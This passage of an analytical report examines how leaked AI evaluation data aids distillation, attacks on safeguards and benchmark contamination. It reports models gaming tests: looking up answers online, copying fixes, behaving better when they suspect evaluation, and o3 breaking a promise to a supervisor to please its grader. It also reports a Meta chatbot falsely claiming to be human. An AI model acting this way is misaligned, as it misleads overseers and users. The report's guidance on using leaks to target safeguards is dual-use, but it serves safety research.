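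To measure the effect, OpenAI had six attacker models try to extract reasoning, adapting their tactics as they went. They extracted reasoning from earlier questions in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI ran the test itself, and human attackers may find methods that these models didn't. Anthropic reported in October that its new defences had cut the reasoning extracted through its platform by a factor of between 10 and more than 100.

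Another approach is to let copiers see the reasoning but make it less useful for training. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) slightly change the probabilities with which the teacher picks its tokens, so that a student learns much less from its output while the teacher stays nearly as capable. The three US agencies similarly recommend subtly altering responses to suspected copiers. Such defences work less well if the student adapts, for instance by concentrating on the examples that are still useful.

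These measures have drawbacks for ordinary customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. 日本時事新聞 adds that when reasoning is discarded, the model has to reason again, which takes more time and money.

These defences don't protect a stored evaluation log. The classifiers check what a model sends to customers, so they don't stop a thief from copying a file from a vendor's database. If the developer recorded the original reasoning, the thief gets it unaltered. The better the defences work, the more a leaked log is worth to a rival that can no longer extract the reasoning from the model.

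### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from responses that don't mention them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with, say, cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained a student on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answered "cat".

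Cloud and colleagues found that the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, the general-purpose models from which developers start post-training. A rival that uses a different base model is therefore less likely to copy a competitor's hidden preferences or faults unknowingly. The researchers also proved that if both models start from the same parameters and the teacher has changed only slightly, a small step of training on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in the teacher's direction or leaves them where they are. The proof doesn't cover models that started from different parameters.

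A rival normally trains its own base model, so training that model on another company's leaked responses should pass on little beyond what is visible in the text. Other traits would be more likely to carry over if the rival had started from the other company's open model and the leaked responses came from a close relative of that model.

The effect may be even narrower than that. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it, in open models, to LoRA, a training method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. If that is right, a rival that trains all of its model's parameters has less to worry about. Ordinary imitation would still pass on a teacher's visible habits, such as its tone, favourite phrases and refusals, whatever the base model.

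### What customers can't get

Customers can't get responses from an unreleased model, but often only for a few weeks. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. A rival that can do this gains only a head start from a leak. A leak is worth more if the developer doesn't intend to release the model to everyone, as with Claude Mythos Preview, because it could be a rival's only source of training examples from that model. The Next Web reports that all the campaigns Anthropic described in September targeted generally available models rather than Mythos. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a "Fable or Mythos-class" model. That model was probably the publicly available Fable 5, since the US agencies accuse Moonshot of using Fable 5's data.

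Hidden reasoning stays hidden after a model's release, so leaked reasoning keeps its value longer than leaked answers. A rival's gain depends on how much leaks. A few dozen examples would show how the model approaches problems but would do little to train a student model, while the logs of a large test could contain thousands of long attempts at difficult tasks. A vendor's files may contain less reasoning than a developer's, because a developer can send its contractors only the answers. However, some of the pairs in the Mercor samples apparently did include reasoning.

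Experts' judgments aren't available through a model's API. A customer who asks Claude to grade two answers gets Claude's opinion, not a physician's. A rival could hire its own physicians, perhaps through the same vendor, so for ordinary medical questions a leak mostly saves it money. The saving can be large. If a physician needs 20 minutes to compare two answers carefully, 10,000 judgments take more than 3,300 hours.

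## What leaked data shows about safety training and weak points

Leaked responses from a safety test can be useful even to someone who has no model to train. In such a test, a model is given requests that its developer wants it to refuse, usually mixed with harmless ones that look similar, and a grader marks how it handled each. A reader of the leaked file can work out which kinds of request the model refuses, what the developer told its graders to penalise, and which faults the developer already knows about.

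### Where a model refuses

A refusal is a response that gives the user none of the information they asked for. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) note that the model may have learned to refuse in post-training, or a separate classifier may have blocked the request and returned a stock reply.

Similar requests with different outcomes reveal more than a single refusal, because a reader can compare them to work out which feature of a request led the model to refuse. Suppose a tester asks how a door lock works, how to open one's own front door without the key, and how to open a neighbour's. If the model refuses only the third, the refusal apparently depends on whose door it is. If it still refuses when the tester claims to be a locksmith, stating a profession apparently doesn't help. With several thousand prompts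 and responses, a reader could train a small classifier to predict which other requests the model would refuse.

The predictions would be least reliable for borderline requests, which the model may refuse on one attempt and answer on the next. If the model refuses a request 70% of the time, a file with one response per prompt has a 30% chance of containing an answer to that request.

A chatbot can respond safely without refusing. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries a Reuters report from August 2025, describes Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. Under these rules, if a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless and covering herself with her hands, the chatbot could instead draw her holding an enormous fish. Software that searched a log for stock refusal phrases would count this response as compliance.

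Anyone can test a public model's limits by sending it requests, although the developer may suspend an account that sends hundreds of dangerous ones. Customers can't see which requests the model would have answered if a classifier had not blocked them, but an attacker could learn this from a leaked log that records the model's responses separately from the classifier's decisions. The attacker would then know which requests depend on a single safeguard.

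### What graders had to penalise

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open-weight models that label content according to a written policy the user supplies. A company that uses one as a safety grader sends the policy along with the text to be judged, so a log of the grader's inputs would contain the full policy.

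A log with only the grader's verdicts and reasoning is a poorer guide to the grading rules. OpenAI warns that the written reasoning of these models can include invented content that matches neither its own policies nor the one supplied. The verdicts can be wrong too. In one internal test, OpenAI gave the graders several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the grader got every policy right. The larger of the two models did so 46.3% of the time, and OpenAI's internal grader 52.2%. This measure is strict, since a grader that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. Still, a reader would need many verdicts to reconstruct a rule.

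Rules for human graders are easier to use because they come with examples. Meta's document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should accept when building and training its chatbots. For the request "kids fighting", it allowed a picture of a boy punching a girl but not a realistic one of a small girl impaling another.

Missing rules can be just as informative. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, which reprints Reuters' reports on Meta, includes an example in which a chatbot tells someone that healing crystals are a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer. Meta's document allowed this because the company had no rule that information must be accurate. But "acceptable" only meant that a grader shouldn't reject the response, and the document said acceptable outputs weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The example therefore doesn't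 show that Meta rewarded its models for false medical claims.

### Which faults the developer knows about

Developers record known faults in many places besides rubrics. In August 2025, US senator Josh Hawley demanded several such records from Meta. *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025) lists evaluator guidelines, "known gaps/exceptions", incident logs, risk registers and red-team reports, which are findings from people who attacked the company's systems on its behalf. Some of these describe problems in plain language, as the manuals on Bard's faults do.

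A test log contains the same information in a less convenient form. If the developer ran one set of prompts on several versions of a model, a reader can compare the results for each prompt across versions. If the first version failed a prompt and later versions passed it, the developer probably fixed the fault. If every version failed it, the developer couldn't fix the fault or didn't think it urgent, and the released model is more likely to have it.

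An attacker can check whether a fault still exists by trying the leaked prompt on the public model. For a regulator or a court, the date of the record may matter more than whether the fault remains, because it can prove that the company knew about the fault.

### An attacker needs only one failure

Suppose a leaked file contains responses to 300 dangerous requests, one for each, and the model handled them all safely. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the responses are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

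(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>

A model with a 1% failure rate would have a 4.9% chance of completing the test without a failure, and a model with a higher rate would have an even smaller chance. So by the usual 95% standard, the true rate for a model with no failures is below about 1%, but only for requests like the ones in the test.

Now suppose the model failed on six of the 300 requests. The estimated failure rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. A competitor would want this rate to find out whether its own model is safer, but 300 responses don't measure it well. If the competitor's model fails on three of the same 300 requests, its interval is 0.2% to 2.9%, which overlaps heavily with the first. Comparing the models request by request doesn't settle the question either. Even if they failed on entirely different requests, two equally safe models would split nine failures at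 least as unevenly as six to three about half the time.

An attacker needs only one of the six requests and has no use for the failure rate. Without the leak, an attacker would have to try about 50 similar requests on average to find one that worked. If the model failed only 0.1% of the time, the average would be 1,000, and each attempt would give the developer another chance to notice. A leaked failure therefore saves an attacker more work when the model is safer.

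Some of the six failures may be flukes. If three of the 300 requests always produced a harmful answer and the other 297 did so 1% of the time, the test would yield about six failures on average, half of them flukes. The attacker could find the reliable ones by repeating each request a few times. The attacker could also look at the subjects of the failures. If five of the six were among 30 requests about one subject, the failure rate for that subject would be 17%, with an interval of about 6% to 35%. That estimate is imprecise, but an attacker could still use it to decide where to look.

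Developers can publish failure rates without giving away the requests. OpenAI did so for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the share of responses that its grader models judged unsafe:

| Type of request | Standard test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 30.8% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.0% | 3.3% |

OpenAI designed the harder test to produce failures, using longer conversations that are closer to real use. The same model may fail almost never or almost a third of the time, depending on the requests, so a leaked failure rate means little without the requests behind it. A competitor can read these rates for free. An attacker can see which subjects the model handles worst, but still has to find a request that works.

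### Records from pre-mitigation models

The most sensitive safety records come from pre-mitigation models, because these models answer dangerous requests. In the invented example, the released model's log contains six harmful answers. A log of its pre-mitigation version on the same requests could contain nearly 300. Many might be wrong, since a model can comply with a request without being able to answer it correctly. If 70% were right, the log would contain about 210 correct answers, but an attacker who lacked the expertise to check them wouldn't know which they were unless the grades leaked too.

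A developer can respond to a leaked request by training the next version of the model to refuse it, but a leaked answer remains just as useful after the developer has fixed or withdrawn the model. Scores and multiple-choice answers are much less hazardous because they can show that a model has a dangerous ability, for example that it got 72% of the chemistry questions right, without teaching anybody chemistry.

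Developers rarely let outsiders test pre-mitigation versions of their models, so Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI had to estimate the abilities of four models from 2024 without them. They gave the released models about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that is relevant to weapons but harmless enough that the models almost never refused to answer. Each score is a lower bound on what the model knew. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%.

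To test the safeguards, the researchers had GPT-4o turn the questions into open-ended requests that a would-be weapon maker might send. They kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe, then used an automatic grader to decide whether each model complied. GPT-4o complied with 50% (about 20 requests) and the other three models with 10–15% (four to six). That gap is too large to be luck, but the differences among the other three are too small to rank them.

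Bowen and colleagues argue that neither measurement is enough on its own. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused about equally often, but o1 knew more, so anyone who got past its safeguards would have gained more. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), their summary of the work, uses cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. By those standards, OpenAI needed better safeguards on GPT-4o, while for o1 the priority was to stop anyone from stealing or retraining the model. They describe the cut-offs as arbitrary, and multiple-choice knowledge is a loose guide to how much practical help a model could give with a weapon.

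An attacker could use leaked test results to decide whether a model is worth attacking. Results for the released model show how hard it is to get past the safeguards, and results from before the safeguards were added show what harmful help the model could give without them. If the developer stores the two sets separately, an attacker would at least have to steal both to make that comparison.

Pre-mitigation records of open-weight models are less sensitive, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. Bowen and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3 models, which then refused far less often and kept their accuracy on the chemistry questions. A closed model's answers also become less sensitive once an open model can give equally good ones. In cybersecurity, open models take six to seven months to catch up, if Barry's estimate of the lag holds for dangerous skills too.

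Bowen and colleagues want developers to give government agencies access to pre-mitigation versions of models and detailed results, under strict security. The public would learn at least whether a model had crossed set thresholds of dangerous ability. They acknowledge that making a pre-mitigation version just for testing creates a security risk, but think restricted access can manage it. However, their proposal would give more organisations copies of the most hazardous records.

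### Whether safeguards should be secret

Bucknall and colleagues warn that leaked details make safeguards easier to bypass, which is a reason for secrecy, and research on informed attackers supports their warning. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The attackers also had skill, time and computing power, so the result doesn't show how much knowing the design helped. It does show that a defence that rarely fails against attackers who don't adapt may still fail often if its design leaks.

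Critics of secrecy can draw the opposite lesson from the same result. A safeguard that works only while nobody understands it will fail as soon as an employee talks or a persistent user figures it out. Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since the 1880s, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Open designs also let outside researchers find flaws before criminals do.

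The comparison with ciphers is limited because a model is harder to fix after a leak. A cipher key is a small secret that its owner can replace in minutes. A model's tendency to refuse has no key, and changing it takes more training, which may open new gaps. Kerckhoffs's rule therefore supports building safeguards that still work after disclosure, but it is a poor reason to publish the weaknesses of safeguards that don't.

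Developers already publish a good deal about how they want their models to behave. Anthropic released a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants and reserves firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should respond and gives examples. These documents are of very little use to an attacker, who could learn that a model should refuse to help with a biological weapon just by asking it. A list of requests that get the model to help anyway would be directly useful until the developer fixed those failures.

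Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the non-profit evaluator adopted in August 2026, makes a similar distinction. It treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if malicious actors could soon do real harm with it and a specific fix is feasible. This category includes jailbreaks that work on almost any request. Transluce generally tells the developer about a vulnerability first and, for systems already in public use, publishes within 60 days. For behavioural flaws, such as flattery or manipulation, it decides case by case, based partly on whether publicity would help customers choose safer products. It may withhold hazardous details altogether. It may also withhold some of the prompts that exposed a flaw, so that it can later check whether the developer fixed the flaw itself or only the published examples.

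Some material falls between principles and failures, such as the exact score at which a classifier blocks a message. Publishing that score would help researchers judge the safeguard, but it would also help attackers plan around it. A company's graders also may not follow the principles it publishes. After the Meta leak, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called internal rule documents some of the best documentation of how these systems can be expected to behave. He understood why Meta had kept its rules confidential, but wanted developers to be more open about such decisions.

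### The leak of Meta's chatbot rules

The Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", is the clearest case of a leak of grading rules serving the public. Reuters reported on 14 August 2025 that the rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They did forbid describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

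The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, but readers couldn't tell from the responses alone whether the safeguards had failed or Meta allowed it. The leaked rules permitted it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, which it said prohibited such content. It also admitted that it had enforced those policies inconsistently.

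A second Reuters report that day described the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive difficulties after a stroke. A Meta chatbot had assured him that it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later. His family gave Reuters the transcript, and the leaked document didn't prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. Together, the transcript and the document show that the chatbot did things Meta's rules allowed, which neither would have shown alone, but they don't prove that a stricter rule would have prevented his death.

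Meta removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters sent it questions but before the story came out. It left other passages that Reuters had flagged unchanged and declined to provide the new version. Removing passages from the standards doesn't retrain a model, and Hawley, who opened a Senate investigation the day after the story came out, demanded to know which changes Meta had made to its products. He also asked for every draft of the standards. According to Fox News, Meta missed the first deadline and later began to hand over documents.

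Other officials cited the leak. MLex's *More than 40 US state AGs demand companies end predatory AI interactions* (2025) reports that on 25 August attorneys general from 42 states and two US territories wrote to 13 AI companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. Quartz reports that their letter referred to the "recent revelations" about Meta. Senator Edward Markey quoted the leaked rule in a letter urging Meta to keep minors off its chatbots, a request he had made before.

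The leak's role in later events is less certain. In September the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children and monitor them after release. The FTC's announcement (2025) doesn't mention the leaked document. In January 2026 Meta announced that teenagers would soon lose access to its AI characters, but Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) notes that this was the week before a scheduled trial over harm to children from its apps. Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) reports that in October Meta let parents see the topics their children discuss with its AI app, though not the conversations. By then Meta had been under pressure from several sources for more than a year.

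Another leak showed that Meta had changed at least its written rules. Business Insider obtained newer guidelines that contractors were using to test Meta's chatbot, and Fox News summarised them. The chatbot now had to refuse all sexual roleplay involving minors, but it could still explain in general terms how grooming works, so that people could recognise it.

An attacker would have gained little from the passages about children, because they described something the chatbots were allowed to do and nobody needed to get around a safeguard. Reuters also contacted the company first and gave it time to act, much as Transluce would with a vulnerability, whereas the thieves who took Mercor's data offered it to anyone who would pay.

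## How a leak spoils the test

Suppose that a quarter of a test's questions have leaked and a model has memorised the answers. Without the leak it would have scored 60%. It now gets all of the leaked quarter right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 25% + 0.75 × 60% = 70%. If *m* is the share of questions it has memorised and *t* is its score without the leak, the score it actually gets is

*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*t*

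Anyone who knows *m* can work back to the score without the leak:

*t* = (*s* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

Without knowing *m*, a reader can't tell what a score of 70% means:

| Share memorised | Score without the leak |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 40% | 50% |

The leak adds *m*(1 − *t*) to a model's score, where *m* is the share of answers it has memorised and *t* is the score it would have got without the leak, so weaker models gain more. With a quarter of the answers memorised, a model that would have scored 20% gains 20 points, while one that would have scored 90% gains 2.5. If every model has memorised the same questions, their order stays the same and the gaps between them shrink by a quarter. If only one model has memorised them, the order can change. A model that would have scored 60% then scores 70% and appears to lead an unaffected 65% model by 5 points, although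 it is really 5 points behind.

The formula assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the others and that the model has memorized all of them. If the model would have got 80% of the leaked questions right anyway, the leak raises its score only to 65%. If it has memorized them imperfectly and gets 90% right, it scores 67.5%.

### Why the leaked share is rarely known

Outside evaluators can't search a developer's training data for leaked questions, and a developer that searches for exact copies will miss paraphrases and translations. Finding a question in the data also doesn't show that the model memorised it. A rival that bought stolen questions has no reason to tell anyone. Tasks from Mercor's benchmarks turned up in the stolen samples, but outsiders can't tell how many leaked or which models, if any, were trained on them.

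Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, gives a typical example. On MLE-bench, a test built from past Kaggle competitions, Meta's Muse Spark scored 15.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 52.0. Meta's staff read the records and thought the two rival models seemed to recall winning solutions in some competitions. They didn't say how many, so nobody can use the formula to correct the scores. Memory might explain most of the rivals' lead, which would suit Meta, or hardly any of it.

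A model with internet access during a test can also benefit from a leak after its training ended. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, calls this solution contamination. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up the answer online, and one in which o3 did. CAISI had also left one answer in a configuration file that the models could open. In July 2026 OpenAI models went further and took evaluation answers from Hugging Face. Cutting off internet access prevents such searches, but a model can still use answers it has already memorised.

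### Training for the kind of question

A developer can raise its model's score without seeing any leaked questions if it knows what kind of question to expect. Suppose it learns that a medical test is mostly about drug interactions. It writes 10,000 questions on that subject and trains the model on them, and the model's score rises from 60% to 70%. The model is better at drug interactions, so it would also get 70% on new questions about them. But it may be no better at recognising a stroke, and a customer who takes the score as a measure of medical skill will overestimate the model.

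In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer does best by training only for those. If the evaluator draws tasks at random and in secret, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks might come up. That can include skills the evaluator has never thought of testing, because the developer doesn't know what the evaluator knows.

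Secrecy wears off with repeated use, because each round shows the developer some of the tasks. Truong and colleagues derive an upper limit on the resulting harm, measured as how far the model falls short of the most socially useful one the developer could have built. The limit is proportional to

*n* / (*n* + *N*)

where *n* is the number of tasks revealed so far and *N* is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and 8 revealed per round, the limit reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds. With 32 per round, it reaches 80%. Revealing fewer tasks slows this down but makes the scores noisier, since a score based on 8 tasks has twice the standard error of one based on 32.

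These results come from proofs and a simulation, and real developers may be slower to exploit what they learn. Still, they suggest that a leaked test plan could do damage even if no questions leaked, because a rival would learn in a day what it would otherwise have to piece together over many rounds of scores.

### Evidence from Chatbot Arena

In a well-known experiment from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how access to a test's data raises scores. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two unnamed models. They fine-tuned a model several times with the same training budget but different shares of Arena data, then tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from the Arena. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% when trained with 70% Arena data. That is a gain of 26 percentage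 points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 112%. The model improved little on other tasks, which suggests that it had learned to do better on this kind of test rather than improved in general.

Access to this data was very uneven. A developer that serves its own model receives every prompt that visitors send to that model, so the developers whose models appear most often collect the most data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The effect resembles a leak that reaches only some of the competitors, although nobody stole the data.

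The paper also objects that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To show the effect of luck alone, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The likely gain from picking the best of many versions is less clear, because the paper puts it at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

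The Arena's organisers replied that the paper contained factual errors and that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. They also pointed out that the 112% figure comes from ArenaHard, where a language model is the judge, not from visitors' votes. That objection is fair, because a model tuned for ArenaHard might not gain as much on the Arena, even though the two sets of rankings correlate at 98.6%. Their point about published scores doesn't address the complaint about unequal data. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the site, so both sides have a stake in the dispute.

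### When a model recognises a safety test

A safety test can mislead even if the model has memorised nothing, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would with a real user. For tests of traits such as honesty and flattery, Meta used a classifier to flag any hint in Muse Spark's reasoning that the model suspected it was being tested.

In the summary of Meta's report, Muse Spark's rate of voiced suspicion is 19.8% on public tests and 2.0% on internal ones. The detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%, which fit the results for individual tests much better if every test counts equally. Pooling all the responses instead gives 9.9% and 1.2%. The public average is high mainly because of DeceptionBench, where Muse Spark voiced suspicion in about 36% of responses, compared with 7% to 12% on the other public tests.

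Meta then compared the responses in which the model voiced suspicion with the rest. It found a significant difference on three tests, out of 20 by one count in its report and ten by another. All three were public:

| Test and measure | With suspicion | Without |
|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench: declines questions it can't answer | 82% | 57% |
| CharXiv Missing Images: invents details of an absent image | 14% | 32% |
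| IHEval: follows the right instruction when several conflict | 87% | 82% |

The model behaved better each time it was suspicious, but suspicion may not be the reason. If a question refers to a missing chart, a model that notices will both suspect a trick and avoid inventing an answer. Meta makes no causal claim. Even if suspicion caused the whole difference on AbstentionBench, it would have raised the overall score by only about 2 points, because the model voiced suspicion in 8.5% of responses. The effect could be larger if the model was often suspicious without writing it down.

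The internal tests can't show whether suspicion matters there. In two of them, the model voiced suspicion only three times per test, which is far too few for a comparison.

### Exposure or style?

The gap between Muse Spark's results on public and internal tests may be evidence that publication spoils a safety test. Meta suggests that the model may have encountered discussions of the public tests during training, but also that the internal scenarios may just have seemed more realistic.

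Some of Meta's other results suggest that exposure isn't the whole explanation. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, is also public, but the model voiced suspicion on only 0.9% of its biology questions and 2.1% of its chemistry questions. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, used its own private tests on Muse Spark and still saw the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had ever observed.

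The style of the tests would explain both results. A chemistry exam question looks like something a student might ask, whereas a story in which an AI finds incriminating emails an hour before its shutdown looks like a test. When Meta asked Muse Spark outright whether tasks were part of an evaluation, it recognised 66% of those about loss of control and 33% of those about chemistry and biology. It often cited contrived crises as a sign of a test. Exposure may still matter indirectly, because a model could learn the style of a private test from public descriptions of similar ones. Apollo has published a lot about its methods, and Muse Spark sometimes named Apollo in its reasoning.

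Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing new scenarios in the style of DeceptionBench, keeping them private, and measuring how often the model suspects they are tests. A rate near 36% would point to style, and a rate near 1% to exposure. Meta doesn't report such an experiment. If style is the main cause, leaking Meta's internal tests would do them little immediate harm, though many leaked transcripts could teach later models what realistic tests look like.

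Recognising a test can by itself change a model's behaviour. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, began each model's reasoning with a statement that it was being evaluated. Across 17 models, this raised the rate of safe responses by 33% on average, and QwQ-32B's rate rose from 9% to 98%. Because the researchers supplied the statement, the experiment doesn't show how often models reach that conclusion unprompted.

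Another of their experiments is closer to a leak. Models that could consult records of their five most recent test conversations were 2.55 times as likely to recognise a test, and their safety scores were 28.2% higher. But these models had the records in front of them during the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn as much from transcripts scattered through its training data.

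### What a model may learn about its grader

A leaked rubric could also spoil a test by teaching future models what graders reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acts on such knowledge when that knowledge comes from training documents. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

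The researchers generated thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents about what o3's grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the leadership demands honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. This conflict matters because otherwise a model might adopt the grader's preference, assuming that everyone shares it. The documents never described a model acting on these preferences, so neither copy had examples to imitate.

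Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and got a programming task that it couldn't finish without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it trained on any of the documents, so nearly all of its change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task about falsifying reports. The late version also sided with the grader more than the early one did on matters of taste, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks.

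This suggests that a model can pick up a grader's preferences from ordinary text and apply them in a task that doesn't mention them. If leaked rubrics or grading guidelines got into training data, a model might learn what safety graders look for and do it mainly when it expects grading. Its good score would be weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Replacing the questions wouldn't help, because the model would have learned the grader's preferences rather than any answers.

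The experiment doesn't show that this has happened, or that a real leak would be enough. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents, not leaked rubrics. There were about 4,600 documents for each of the two parties, they stated the grader's preference repeatedly, and the model trained on nothing else at that stage. The two sets came to about 20 million tokens, and a leak of that size would make up two parts in a million of a 10-trillion-token training set. A typical rubric is also much less direct than the invented documents. It might award six points for mentioning a drug interaction, and a model would have to infer from such items what the grader cares about in general.

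The study has other limits. It followed a single training run, used mostly short programming tasks, and found that models didn't always recall what the documents had taught them. Developers normally add safety training before release, which might weaken the effect. The early version of o3 reacted much less than the late one, so a leaked rubric probably matters more for a model that has already learned to tailor its behavior to its grader. Such a model is also the most likely to exploit gaps in a rubric during training.

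### Finding out whether a test has leaked

Test designers can put a long random code, often called a canary, in every file of a test and nowhere else. A developer can search its training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. An outsider can give a model the first half of the code and see whether it produces the second. If the second half has 16 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, the probability of guessing it by chance is about one in 18 billion billion.

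BIG-bench, a large public benchmark from 2022, carries a marker string, which keeps the test out of training data only if the developer filters for it. OpenAI found parts of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training data and left the benchmark out of the results it reported in 2023.

A marker also works only if whoever copies the test copies the marker too. A thief can delete it, and a contractor who pastes one question into a forum will probably leave it out. A model may be able to complete the marker only because it learned it from a web page about the benchmark that contains none of the questions. Even a model trained on the test may fail to complete the marker, since models don't memorise everything in their training data.

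If the evaluator knows which questions leaked, a better method is to compare a model's score on those questions with its score on the rest. Suppose 100 of 400 questions leaked, and a new model gets 90% of those right but 60% of the others. The standard error of that gap is about 4 points, so luck can't explain it. The leaked questions might be easier, but the evaluator can check this with models that finished training before the leak. If those models do equally well on both groups, the new model has probably memorised answers. After a theft like Mercor's, however, the evaluator may not know which questions leaked.

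### Replacing what leaked

The obvious fix is to write new questions to the same design. If a model scores 70% on the old set and 58% on the new one, it may have memorised the old questions, or the new ones may be harder. If models known not to have seen the old questions drop by 5 points, that leaves 7 points to explain, which is only about twice the standard error when each set has 400 questions. An evaluator might pay for 400 new questions and still be unsure whether the model had memorised the old ones, though it would have a clean test.

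New questions take a lot of time if experts have to write them. If a question like the one about warfarin takes three hours of physicians' time, including the rubric and a review, then 400 of them take 1,200 hours. The evaluator also has to run older models on the new set to keep the scores comparable, and some of those models may no longer be available. Truong and colleagues think the harder part is often getting new tests into use. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

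Some tests are much easier to renew. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) uses a program to generate new two-player card games on demand, so a leaked game takes almost no effort to replace. This suits games because a computer can write the rules and determine the winner. Nobody has an equally simple way to make new tests of medical advice. The LiveBench benchmark updates its questions monthly from recent sources. CAISI mixes private tasks with public ones in its own version of CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, so a leak of the public tasks would spoil only part of it.

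New questions of the same kind don't help against a developer that has trained for that kind of question. In that case, Truong and colleagues recommend widening the test to cover skills it has missed, for example by studying user complaints about failures the test didn't predict. In their simulation, the harm from repeated testing kept growing unless the evaluator widened the test, in which case the harm peaked and then declined. It declined faster when the evaluator filled the gaps more quickly.

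When a test would take too much work to repair, the remaining choice is to retire it. A recent example is SWE-bench Verified, 500 programming problems that Meta partly repaired for its own use. The problems are real bugs in open-source software, so the fixes were on the internet before the test existed. In two of 498 tasks, CAISI had already caught o3 downloading a newer version of the software to copy the fix.

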